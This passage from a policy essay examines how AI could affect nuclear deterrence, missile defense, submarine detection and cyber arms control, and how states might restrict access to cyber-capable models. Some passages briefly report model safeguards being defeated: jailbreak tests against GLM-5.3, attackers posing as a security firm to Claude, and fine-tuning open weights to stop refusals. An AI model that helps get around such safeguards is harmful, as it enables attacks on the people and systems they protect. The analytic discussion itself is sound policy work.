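Suppose B's leaders value peace at 0 and a war at −50 if two warheads land on them, −90 if ten land, and −100 if 92 or more land. Without the shield, B does better to strike first only if it thinks the chance that A will attack is above 90 percent. With the shield, the threshold falls to 50 percent, which cancels the increase from 50 to 90 percent that hardened silos produced in the earlier example.

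If A's leaders wait for B's attack, two of their warheads will land, but if they launch at the first warning, 92 will. That gives them a stronger reason to act on a warning that may be false. A could also respond to the shield by building more missiles. To get ten warheads past a shield that stops eight, A needs 18 to survive the first strike. At the same survival rate, that takes an arsenal of 180, which is 80 more than A has now.

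A could respond more safely by putting eight interceptors around its own missile silos. If each saved one missile, 18 would survive and ten would again get through. Defending retaliatory missiles strengthens deterrence, while defending cities can weaken it.

Some strategists would still want B's shield. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described two schools of thought in a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Most academic specialists believe that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States, so being able to destroy the rest gains little and alarms the other side. American policy has long favored "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a state able to limit its losses can make more credible threats.

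The two schools would disagree about the −50 in the example. Leaders who rated the loss of two cities at, say, −85, nearly as bad as losing ten, would strike first only if they thought the chance of attack was above 85 percent, so the shield would give them little reason to do so. But A's leaders can't know which figure B's leaders would use, and will probably plan for the worst.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

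The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Each promised not to build a missile defense for its whole territory. The treaty allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union could defend its capital and the United States its silos, although each could switch once.

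According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, these limits left each country's retaliatory missiles able to get through. The two governments wrote in the treaty's preamble that limiting defenses would help curb the race in offensive arms and make nuclear war less likely. Allowing them to defend silos fits the same logic, because those interceptors would protect missiles that a first strike might otherwise destroy.

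The negotiators also had to deal with equipment that a state could later turn into a missile defense. When the State Department (1972) submitted the treaty to President Richard Nixon, it explained that large radars built for air defense or air traffic control could also serve this purpose. The two sides therefore limited the power of most such radars and agreed to build new early-warning radars only along their borders, facing outward. They agreed not to develop, test or deploy interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. They also defined a missile defense by its purpose, so that a system using new technology would not automatically escape the limits.

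The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree to remain vulnerable to each other. It is weaker evidence for the preamble's prediction about arms racing, since both countries added thousands of warheads over the next 15 years. They might have added more if each had faced a nationwide missile defense, but nobody can test that.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect the following June, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Russia later developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean beneath any missile shield. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), writes that the withdrawal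 and Russian concern about American defenses appear to have contributed to Poseidon's development. The case suggests that a state can restore its ability to retaliate, but the result is a new and alarming weapon. In January 2025, President Trump announced a much more ambitious American missile defense called Golden Dome.

### Finding submarines

If a country strikes first, its missile defenses have to stop only the missiles that survive the strike, so better ways of finding its rival's submarines and missile launchers would make those defenses more effective. Submarines are the hardest to find, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, says AI might create a "transparent ocean" in which they can no longer hide.

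In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) describes a system that might find and track submarines. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. In clear weather, satellites with lasers might find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 meters. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. Pimpale argues that AI could make the system affordable by automating most of the engineering.

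Stefanick (2025) makes the opposite case in *Undersea nuclear forces* and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. American ones can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, and nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. Better algorithms can't fully compensate for a quieter target, because a detector sensitive enough to catch a very faint signal also raises more false alarms. Suppose a sensor network divides the ocean into a million patches and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every thousand empty ones. A state looking for ten submarines would get about 1,000 false alarms, even if its rival used no decoys.

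Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect than American ones and must pass close to American allies to reach the open ocean, so they mostly stay in waters that their own forces can defend. Stefanick argues that new technology will probably help them there. Sensors and drones that might find a distant submarine are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast, where they can detect American submarines searching for submarines to attack.

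An attacker would also have to destroy every submarine at nearly the same time. If ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all ten is about 60 percent. Even at 99 percent, it would miss at least one submarine about one time in ten, and that submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

These arguments are strong as long as the side hiding its weapons keeps up with the side searching for them. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. The Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all. Still, a state that is slow to respond to AI could become more vulnerable for some years.

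### Finding mobile missiles

AI seems better suited to finding truck-mounted missile launchers, which Russia and China rely on heavily. It can search far more satellite images than human analysts can, and armed forces can train it on photographs of launchers in military parades.

Even so, locating a launcher is only part of the problem. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) shows this using a model from RAND, an American research institute. A launcher on a truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour can travel almost seven kilometers during a missile's ten-minute flight. In the model, an attacker using submarine-launched missiles with that flight time needed three large nuclear warheads to cover one launcher. Cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it with one or two.

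The result suggests a type of arms control that does not restrict AI. Geist and Lohn proposed that states could agree to keep the weapons best suited to attacking mobile missiles a set distance from them. Inspectors can find missile bases more easily than they can find an algorithm.

Defenders also have cheap ways to make their launchers harder to track, such as putting nets over roads, building decoy trucks or driving the launchers faster. At workshops that RAND held in 2017, some AI researchers expected that states could also trick image-recognition software, while nuclear specialists were more inclined to think that AI would find the launchers. Some participants thought the task would be too complex for AI. Progress since then has weakened that view, but attackers still have to deal with decoys and the time a missile takes to arrive.

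Some countermeasures create new dangers. Russia once planned to rely more on mobile missiles, but according to Geist and Lohn, fear of American targeting led it to invest again in large silo-based missiles with several warheads. These missiles are valuable targets in known locations, so Russian leaders may feel they have to launch them before an attack arrives.

### Cheaper interceptors and better software

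Cost has been a major obstacle to a national missile shield. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the shield. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

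Pimpale's figures show how hard that would be. At two American rocket companies, research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of this for free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 percent of what they spend now, so costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper parts and assembly. Pimpale considers this possible because much of the price of a part covers its design and testing. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But suppliers would have to pass those savings on, and even a tenfold fall would be far short of the hundredfold fall that the interceptor in the illustration requires.

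AI might improve a shield sooner by helping it recognize decoys. Suppose each of A's ten surviving missiles releases nine decoys that B's shield cannot distinguish from the warhead. The shield faces 100 objects and stops eight, so on average it stops 0.8 warheads and about nine get through. If AI enables B to recognize every decoy, the same interceptors stop eight warheads and two get through. A software update could weaken A's deterrent as much as a large purchase of interceptors would. But B would need good data on how A's decoys look in flight, and A has a strong incentive to hide the decoys or stage misleading tests.

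Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear torpedo like Poseidon or a bomb smuggled into a port. Fearon concludes that advanced AI is unlikely to make either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defense possible. In a disarming strike, thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. This is a strong reason to doubt that a leader would choose such a strike in peacetime. It is less reassuring in a crisis, when leaders who already expect war may prefer even a poor chance of limiting the damage to waiting.

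### Attacks on command systems

A state that can't destroy all of its rival's missiles might try to stop the rival from ordering a launch. AISI's Zero Energy test showed that AI has advanced very quickly at the hacking this would require. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons could physically attack command systems with little delay.

Nuclear command systems are much harder targets than a company's network. The American command system combines more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. States can isolate the most important computers from outside networks, and some command bunkers are 700 meters underground. Cutting communications also does not always prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has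 Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass launch authority to officers in the field if the leadership is silent.

An attacker would also struggle to know whether its malware worked. It could test the malware on a copy of the network, but only if it knew how the secret original was set up. Pimpale, who is otherwise pessimistic about deterrence, thinks AI is unlikely to disable a rival's launch system outright but might delay the rival's response or make the rival less confident in a warning.

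A failed or limited intrusion may be the greater danger. If a state finds foreign software in its nuclear command system, it can't easily tell whether the intruder was gathering intelligence or preparing an attack. Fear of such intrusions could also lead it to let lower-ranking officers launch weapons. That would make retaliation more certain but also increase the risk of an unauthorized or mistaken launch.

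### Faster warnings and false alarms

Better warning could make both sides safer. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. Geist and Lohn thought AI could help build more reliable systems, which would reduce the pressure to choose between launching on a false alarm and losing the weapons to a real attack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a related argument that automated systems might help guarantee retaliation, because newer weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave leaders less time to respond.

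How far a warning can be trusted depends on how rare real attacks are. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and a system that never misses an attack gives a false alarm one day in 10,000. Only about one alarm in 100 is real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about nine in ten alarms are still false, but officers who see fewer alarms may be more inclined to believe the next one.

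Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment. Kimball also fears that AI will leave commanders less time and offer them a menu of military responses that omits better alternatives. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, makes a similar point about deterrence in general: the theory relies on leaders acting cautiously because they understand the danger, but AI can add speed, bias and reasoning that they can't inspect.

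Designers of AI early-warning systems have no data from a real nuclear exchange to train them on, and an enemy may feed the systems false information. An essay in Foreign Affairs therefore argues that humans must continue to control early warning. Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge to maintain human control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning that might prompt it.

### Fear of a future capability

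AI could weaken stability before it can do any of these things. Geist and Lohn observed that a missile-tracking system only has to look effective to make a rival feel threatened. The rival may respond by building more missiles or preparing to launch them sooner, even if the system would fail in a war.

Jervis's argument about the value of peace helps explain why a state might act before it loses its nuclear deterrent. If it expects the loss within a few years, it has less to gain from continued peace and might consider preventive war or sabotaging its rival's AI projects. Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear attack is unlikely even then, and worries more about a crisis between two frightened states.

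The danger is greatest if one side's AI improves faster than the other can adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that America began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and that the class will serve until late in the century. If AI revealed a weakness in the design, the navy could not quickly replace the submarines. But an attacker also has to build hardware. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, expects armed forces to take years to absorb new AI capabilities. A rival would probably notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have some time to respond.

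Software that finds launchers in images a state already collects requires no visible construction. Winter-Levy notes that a rival might not know about a breakthrough. This could avoid an immediate panic, but it also makes it hard for a government to reassure its rivals, since it can't easily prove that it doesn't have such software.

### What a model assessment should ask

When the attackers are criminals, an assessor can reasonably ask whether a model helps defenders more than attackers, because nobody benefits if a ransomware gang can still retaliate. Between nuclear powers, the assessor also has to ask what the model helps to defend and whether a rival could still retaliate once that defense is in place.

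| Use of a model | What it helps to protect | Likely effect on a rival's ability to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing flaws in one's own nuclear command system | One's own ability to retaliate | None |
| Detecting submarines near one's own missile submarines | One's own ability to retaliate | Little, if the sensors stay close to home |
| Tracking submarines across the open ocean | Ships and cities | Weakens it |
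| Telling warheads from decoys | Cities, or missile silos | Weakens it if the shield covers cities |
| Reducing false alarms | Both countries, from a mistaken launch | None |

A laboratory could not judge most of these uses from a model's general test scores. To assess the effect on submarines, for example, it would need secret information about their noise, the available sensors and the rival's countermeasures. It would also need to know where the armed forces planned to use the model, since the same detection software can protect one country's submarines or threaten another's.

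States might offer each other a narrower assurance than a general limit on AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states could guarantee that their AI development will not undermine others' nuclear deterrents, even if it changes the overall balance of power. It would be hard to make this promise to every nuclear state at once. Geist and Lohn reported that the United States wanted to be able to track a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers, while Russia and China feared that the same technology would eventually threaten their own launchers.

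## Can rules separate offensive from defensive AI?

Jervis thought arms control would be easier if observers could tell offensive from defensive capabilities, because a treaty could then ban only the offensive ones. Such a ban would be very hard to write in cybersecurity. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both start by searching the code for it, so a rule against models that are good at finding flaws would hinder the programmer as well as the criminal.

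Defenders need exploits too, so even a more careful rule that let models find flaws but not write exploits would hinder them. A working exploit is the best proof that a reported flaw is real, and open-source maintainers need such proof because some of Mythos Preview's reports were false or overstated. Companies also pay security firms to break into their networks and explain how they did it.

### Geneva, 1932

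Governments tried to write a rule separating offensive from defensive weapons at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932 with delegations from about 60 states. That spring it took up "qualitative disarmament", the idea that states should give up the kinds of weapons most useful for aggression instead of negotiating over numbers. It asked committees of military experts to identify which land, naval and air weapons were the most offensive, the most effective against national defenses or the most threatening to civilians.

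The experts tended to find that their own countries' weapons were defensive. Britain and the United States, which had the largest battleship fleets, regarded submarines as offensive but not battleships. Several states with weaker navies, which relied on submarines to keep such fleets away from their coasts, took the opposite view. Britain was willing to ban heavy tanks but not lighter ones of the kind its own army used. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to have tanks, submarines or military aircraft. The Germans argued that this was a list of offensive weapons and that the other powers should apply it to themselves.

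Most of these positions were self-serving but not absurd. The same submarine can protect its own coast or starve an island by attacking ships on a trade route. Winston Churchill had foreseen the problem in a 1928 speech that imagined a disarmament conference of zoo animals, where the rhinoceros wanted to ban teeth but considered horns defensive.

Even where most delegations agreed, as on heavy tanks and heavy mobile guns, they could not settle where to set the limit. In June, President Herbert Hoover proposed a much clearer rule, abolishing all tanks, all bombers and all large mobile guns, but the conference never adopted it. Hitler withdrew Germany in October 1933, and the talks died out the following year.

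The talks failed partly over definitions, but also because Germany wanted equality with France and France wanted protection from Germany. No list of weapons could have given both countries what they wanted, but the search for one gave every government another way to bargain for advantage. The same could easily happen with AI. The United States, whose companies have the strongest closed models, could call the release of open weights offensive. China, whose companies make many of the best open-weight models, could say the same of closed models reserved for American agencies and their partners.

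### The controls on intrusion software

A later attempt to control software directly came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. It had 41 members in 2013, and China does not belong to it. In December of that year the members added controls related to "intrusion software", partly because European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

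The members defined intrusion software, roughly, as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections in order to take or change data, or to make a program run someone else's instructions. That definition fits spyware, but it also fits the exploit a researcher writes to prove that a flaw is real. The drafters saw part of this problem, so they left intrusion software itself uncontrolled and restricted the tools for creating, delivering and operating it, and the technology for developing it. This hardly helped researchers, because an explanation of how to exploit a flaw could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

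When the US Commerce Department proposed rules in May 2015 to carry out the controls, it received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands of export licenses. Under the draft, a researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product could have needed a license to tell the company. Commerce dropped the draft, and the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the text of the controls.

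In December 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The exemption depends on who receives the information and why. A researcher needs no license to send a technical description of a flaw to the people responsible for repairing it, but may need one to sell the same description to a foreign spyware company. The rule became workable largely because members stopped trying to sort the technology and sorted its recipients instead. This took them four years, and the American version took effect only in 2022.

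### Six criteria for a workable limit

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared many earlier attempts at arms control in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They concluded that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States' desire for a limit depends on the weapon's military value and how horrible it seems. Their ability to make it work depends on how clear the limit is, whether they can comply, whether compliance can be verified and how many states must take part.

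**Military value** matters most in whether states accept limits on a weapon. They seldom give up one that offers a unique or decisive advantage, and many successful bans cover weapons of little military use. Frontier AI is hard to restrict by this measure because governments expect it to strengthen almost everything their armed forces do. That expectation may be exaggerated, but Scharre and Lamberth note that belief in a "game-changing" technology is itself an obstacle to restraint.

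Horror helped bring about the bans on poison gas and on lasers designed to blind people permanently. A general-purpose model causes no characteristic injury that would arouse the same disgust, but some of its possible uses would, such as designing an epidemic or starting a nuclear war without a human decision. Horror is therefore a better basis for limiting uses than for limiting models. It may also arise too late, since governments did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until somebody had used them.

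Short rules such as "no gas" tend to be clearer, but Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a 19th-century pledge of "no industrialization". In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) put the objection more strongly by arguing that the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find nothing different about it. But states banned exploding bullets without having to define industrial technology, and they could likewise prohibit particular military uses of AI without limiting civilian ones. Scharre and Lamberth advise that early bans on a new technology refer to a weapon's intended purpose, because technical details soon go out of date. The ban on blinding lasers does this, and it works because the designers of a laser weapon usually have one purpose in mind, whereas the purpose of a frontier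 model changes with its user.

Early rules on submarines failed on **ability to comply**, because navies found them impractical to follow in wartime. AI developers could break a rule without meaning to. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. But the Chinese company Z.ai deliberately trained its model GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practice, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A ban on specialized hacking practice would have covered GLM-5.3 but not Mythos Preview, although the two have similar abilities.

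Verification is difficult because an AI-guided missile can look exactly like one without AI, and a state could change the software after the inspectors leave. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a June 2026 statement in which Anthropic warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

**The number of states** is the most favorable criterion. Two countries build most of the leading models, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept complicated agreements partly because there were only two of them. The advantage shrinks as a capability becomes cheaper and more countries acquire it.

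A general limit on frontier models therefore meets at most one of the six criteria well. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons does much better, because the rule is clear, the alternative horrifies many people, and few states have to agree, but it still fails on verification. Scharre and Lamberth also found that complete bans usually outlast rules that allow a weapon for some purposes and forbid it for others, especially in wartime. Nobody can ban AI completely, so AI arms control has to rely on the less durable kind of rule.

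### Giving defenders the model first

A rule that can't distinguish offensive models from defensive ones may still be able to distinguish between their users, as Wassenaar's exemption does. Developers can do this fairly easily for models that run on their own computers. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from commercial release on April 7, 2026, and gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and repairing flaws in important software (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

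Mozilla showed what a capable defender could do with the head start. Firefox 150, released later that month, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of the model had found. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla has its own engineers and can update its users' browsers over the internet, so its experience is weak evidence of what a volunteer project or a hospital could do.

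The head start lasted less than five months. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, gave selected security partners early access and held back the weights for two weeks. Anthropic then tested the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic sells a competing closed model and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

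Early access also requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams need these tools too, and that a few companies with closed models should not control them. The argument suits Z.ai's business, but it has some merit. A single volunteer may maintain code that thousands of banks use, yet never appear on a list of trusted partners.

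A rival government will read the list in yet another way. Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Officials in Beijing can't tell how much of the company's work with American organizations is defensive. Even if every organization in Glasswing only repairs software, those officials have reason to fear that an American agency is using similar models for attacks.

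### Checking who the user is

OpenAI and Anthropic now require organizations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration lets a company exclude known criminals and cut off a customer it catches misusing a model. But it can't reveal what an apparently respectable customer intends to do. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. Criminals can also use stolen accounts or buy access from illegal resellers.

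A model also cannot reliably infer a user's purpose from the work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers had GLM-5.3 attack copies of Firefox. The researchers truthfully called the task a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. According to the paper, their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. Checking the researchers' identity would have given the provider better information than anything in their requests.

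Identity checks stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can't see who has downloaded them, ban a user or withdraw the model. Users can also often train the model to stop refusing requests.

### The Commerce Department's order

In June 2026 the US government tried a much blunter approach, sorting users by nationality. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, for general use, and a related model, Mythos 5, with stronger cybersecurity abilities. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company by letter, in Anthropic's words, to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

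Formally, the letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model, transferring it within a country or giving any foreign person access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that, according to public reports, the government acted after an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Dodge and Hochberg identify the company as Amazon. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that an official said the models should stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take several weeks.

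Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On June 26, Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

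RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports that, under new safeguards, Fable 5 would pass some routine coding and debugging tasks to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The safeguards probably still have trouble separating offensive from defensive use, because someone looking for a bug in their own program makes much the same requests as someone looking for a way into another person's.

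The order's legal basis was uncertain. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, as long as the software itself was not transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users of Fable see only its answers, not its weights or source code. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner in the world. Rozenshtein, however, thought the legal authority "plausible". A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Commerce ended the order a week later.

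Nationality is a poor guide to intent. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost it. In practice both lost it, as did American defenders, who were supposed to be using this time to strengthen their systems. The order showed that a government can withdraw a hosted model from the whole world overnight, but it had no power over models from other countries. On June 16, four days after the letter, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, an American model from February.

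### Buying time instead of keeping control

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, recommends keeping dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner replies that these restrictions can't hold indefinitely, because any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a model that can help a novice attack a power grid costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, it is about $1.2 million. Governments can still find the enormous computing clusters needed to train the most advanced models, but training a model with this dangerous capability no longer requires one.

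Nuclear nonproliferation did not face this problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nonproliferation took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until ordinary soil contained enough. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, and would still miss some bombs.

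Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The preparations need not involve AI. A government can stockpile masks, train water company staff or plan how to restore power after an attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

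Toner supports some restrictions, such as delaying the release of open models with new capabilities, which lengthens the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it by letting defenders start earlier. Her argument covers only misuse. A treaty on the race to build the most advanced models would have a more manageable target, since only a few organizations can afford to build them.

The Commerce Department's order partly resembled this idea, because the official who defended it wanted to give the government time to strengthen its systems. But a buffer is only useful if defenders can work during it. Glasswing gave defenders a powerful model and kept it from most others. The order took such models away from everybody, including defenders, for two weeks.

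### How long is the buffer?

Estimates of the cyber buffer mostly fall between four and seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on short tasks GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched those released about seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

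The last figure does not necessarily mean that the gap is widening again, since the two organizations use different tests. Epoch AI's estimate also implies that GLM-5.3 was about level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview, whereas Anthropic found it close to Mythos Preview. The length of the buffer therefore depends on which skill is measured. Any of a handful of companies could also shorten it by publishing a stronger model.

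Some defenses fit comfortably into six months and others don't.

| Defense | Time or progress so far | Ready within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Updating Firefox for its users | Weekly releases, once Mozilla has a fix | Yes, for users who accept updates |
| Repairing firewalls and similar devices | Median of 32 days, but only about 54% of flaws fully repaired | For about half |
| Repairing open-source flaws found through Glasswing | 217 of 37,966 listed findings marked as fixed after seven months | Mostly not, though many findings may need no repair |
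| Authorizing a vaccine against a new virus | About 340 days for Covid | No |

For firewalls, a longer buffer would help less than one might expect. If owners patched half of the remaining vulnerable devices every 32 days, fewer than 2 percent would still be exposed after 200 days. The actual figure is much higher because many owners never finish patching, and giving them a year instead of six months would not change that. The problem is even worse for industrial equipment, security cameras and building controls, whose owners often don't know what they have and seldom update it, according to a specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*.

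Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but that still leaves attackers time to study a published fix before users receive it. In the Firefox experiments, GLM-5.3 built working attacks from published fixes in under two days, at a cost of about $1,000 each, though similar attempts on Chrome failed. If developers publish fixes evenly through the week and each goes out in the next weekly update, an attacker who needs two days would have a working attack before the update for five fixes in seven. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to send out.

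The end of the buffer has not led to disaster so far. Blanco reports, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, that by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is only weak evidence against the gloomier forecasts, because a month is short and attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no record with its developer. Some of the attacks that Britain's cyber agency reported in November also involved cheap open models.

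Another buffer has already begun with GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network. If the lag stays at six to seven months, anyone may be able to download an equally capable model by about the middle of 2027. Toner concedes that defenses may not be ready if progress is very fast or several new threats arrive together. Biology could be worse, since a vaccine takes longer than the whole cyber buffer, although AISI cautions that its estimate does not apply to other fields. In cybersecurity, owners may have to disconnect machines that nobody can repair in time.

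## Could states verify and enforce limits on frontier AI?

A government that limits its own AI developers will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same. The simplest way to get it is to send inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that even honest states have good reason to refuse them. Inspectors who search a military base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that it exposes a state to attack. If no amount of openness meets both conditions, the rivals keep arming, even though a deal would save both of them money.

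### What inspectors learn

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive international inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had no weapons to hide but expected the United States to use the inspections in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fear was reasonable, since the United States reportedly gathered intelligence through the inspectors. But the obstruction left other governments unsure whether Iraq had given up its weapons programs, which contributed to the 2003 war.

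Governments have had more success with limits they can check from outside. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad arms limits would have required, because inspectors might discover its weaknesses. Limits on battleships worked better for some years because spies could verify them. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor for itself, often with satellites.

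The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was one of the few exceptions. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, many of them on mobile launchers that satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed access to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Both governments accepted narrower inspections, although American officials knew these could miss some cheating.

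Monitoring can deter cheating even if it misses most violations. In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, a state weighs what it would gain by arming in secret against what it would lose if the deal collapsed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret program costs 1 unit a year and has a 10 percent chance of success each year, and that success is worth 60 units more to the state than having no deal. The expected gain from a year of cheating is then 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5 units. Suppose also that the deal is worth 20 units more to the state than no deal, and that the state loses this if the program succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapon, or if inspectors find the program first. If inspectors find an unsuccessful program with probability *t*, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*) units. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile when *t* is above about 17 percent.

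The chance of detection inspectors need depends heavily on how fast the cheater can succeed. If the program has a 30 percent chance of success each year, cheating gains the state 17 on average, and inspectors need about a 79 percent chance of finding the program.

### Where AI fits

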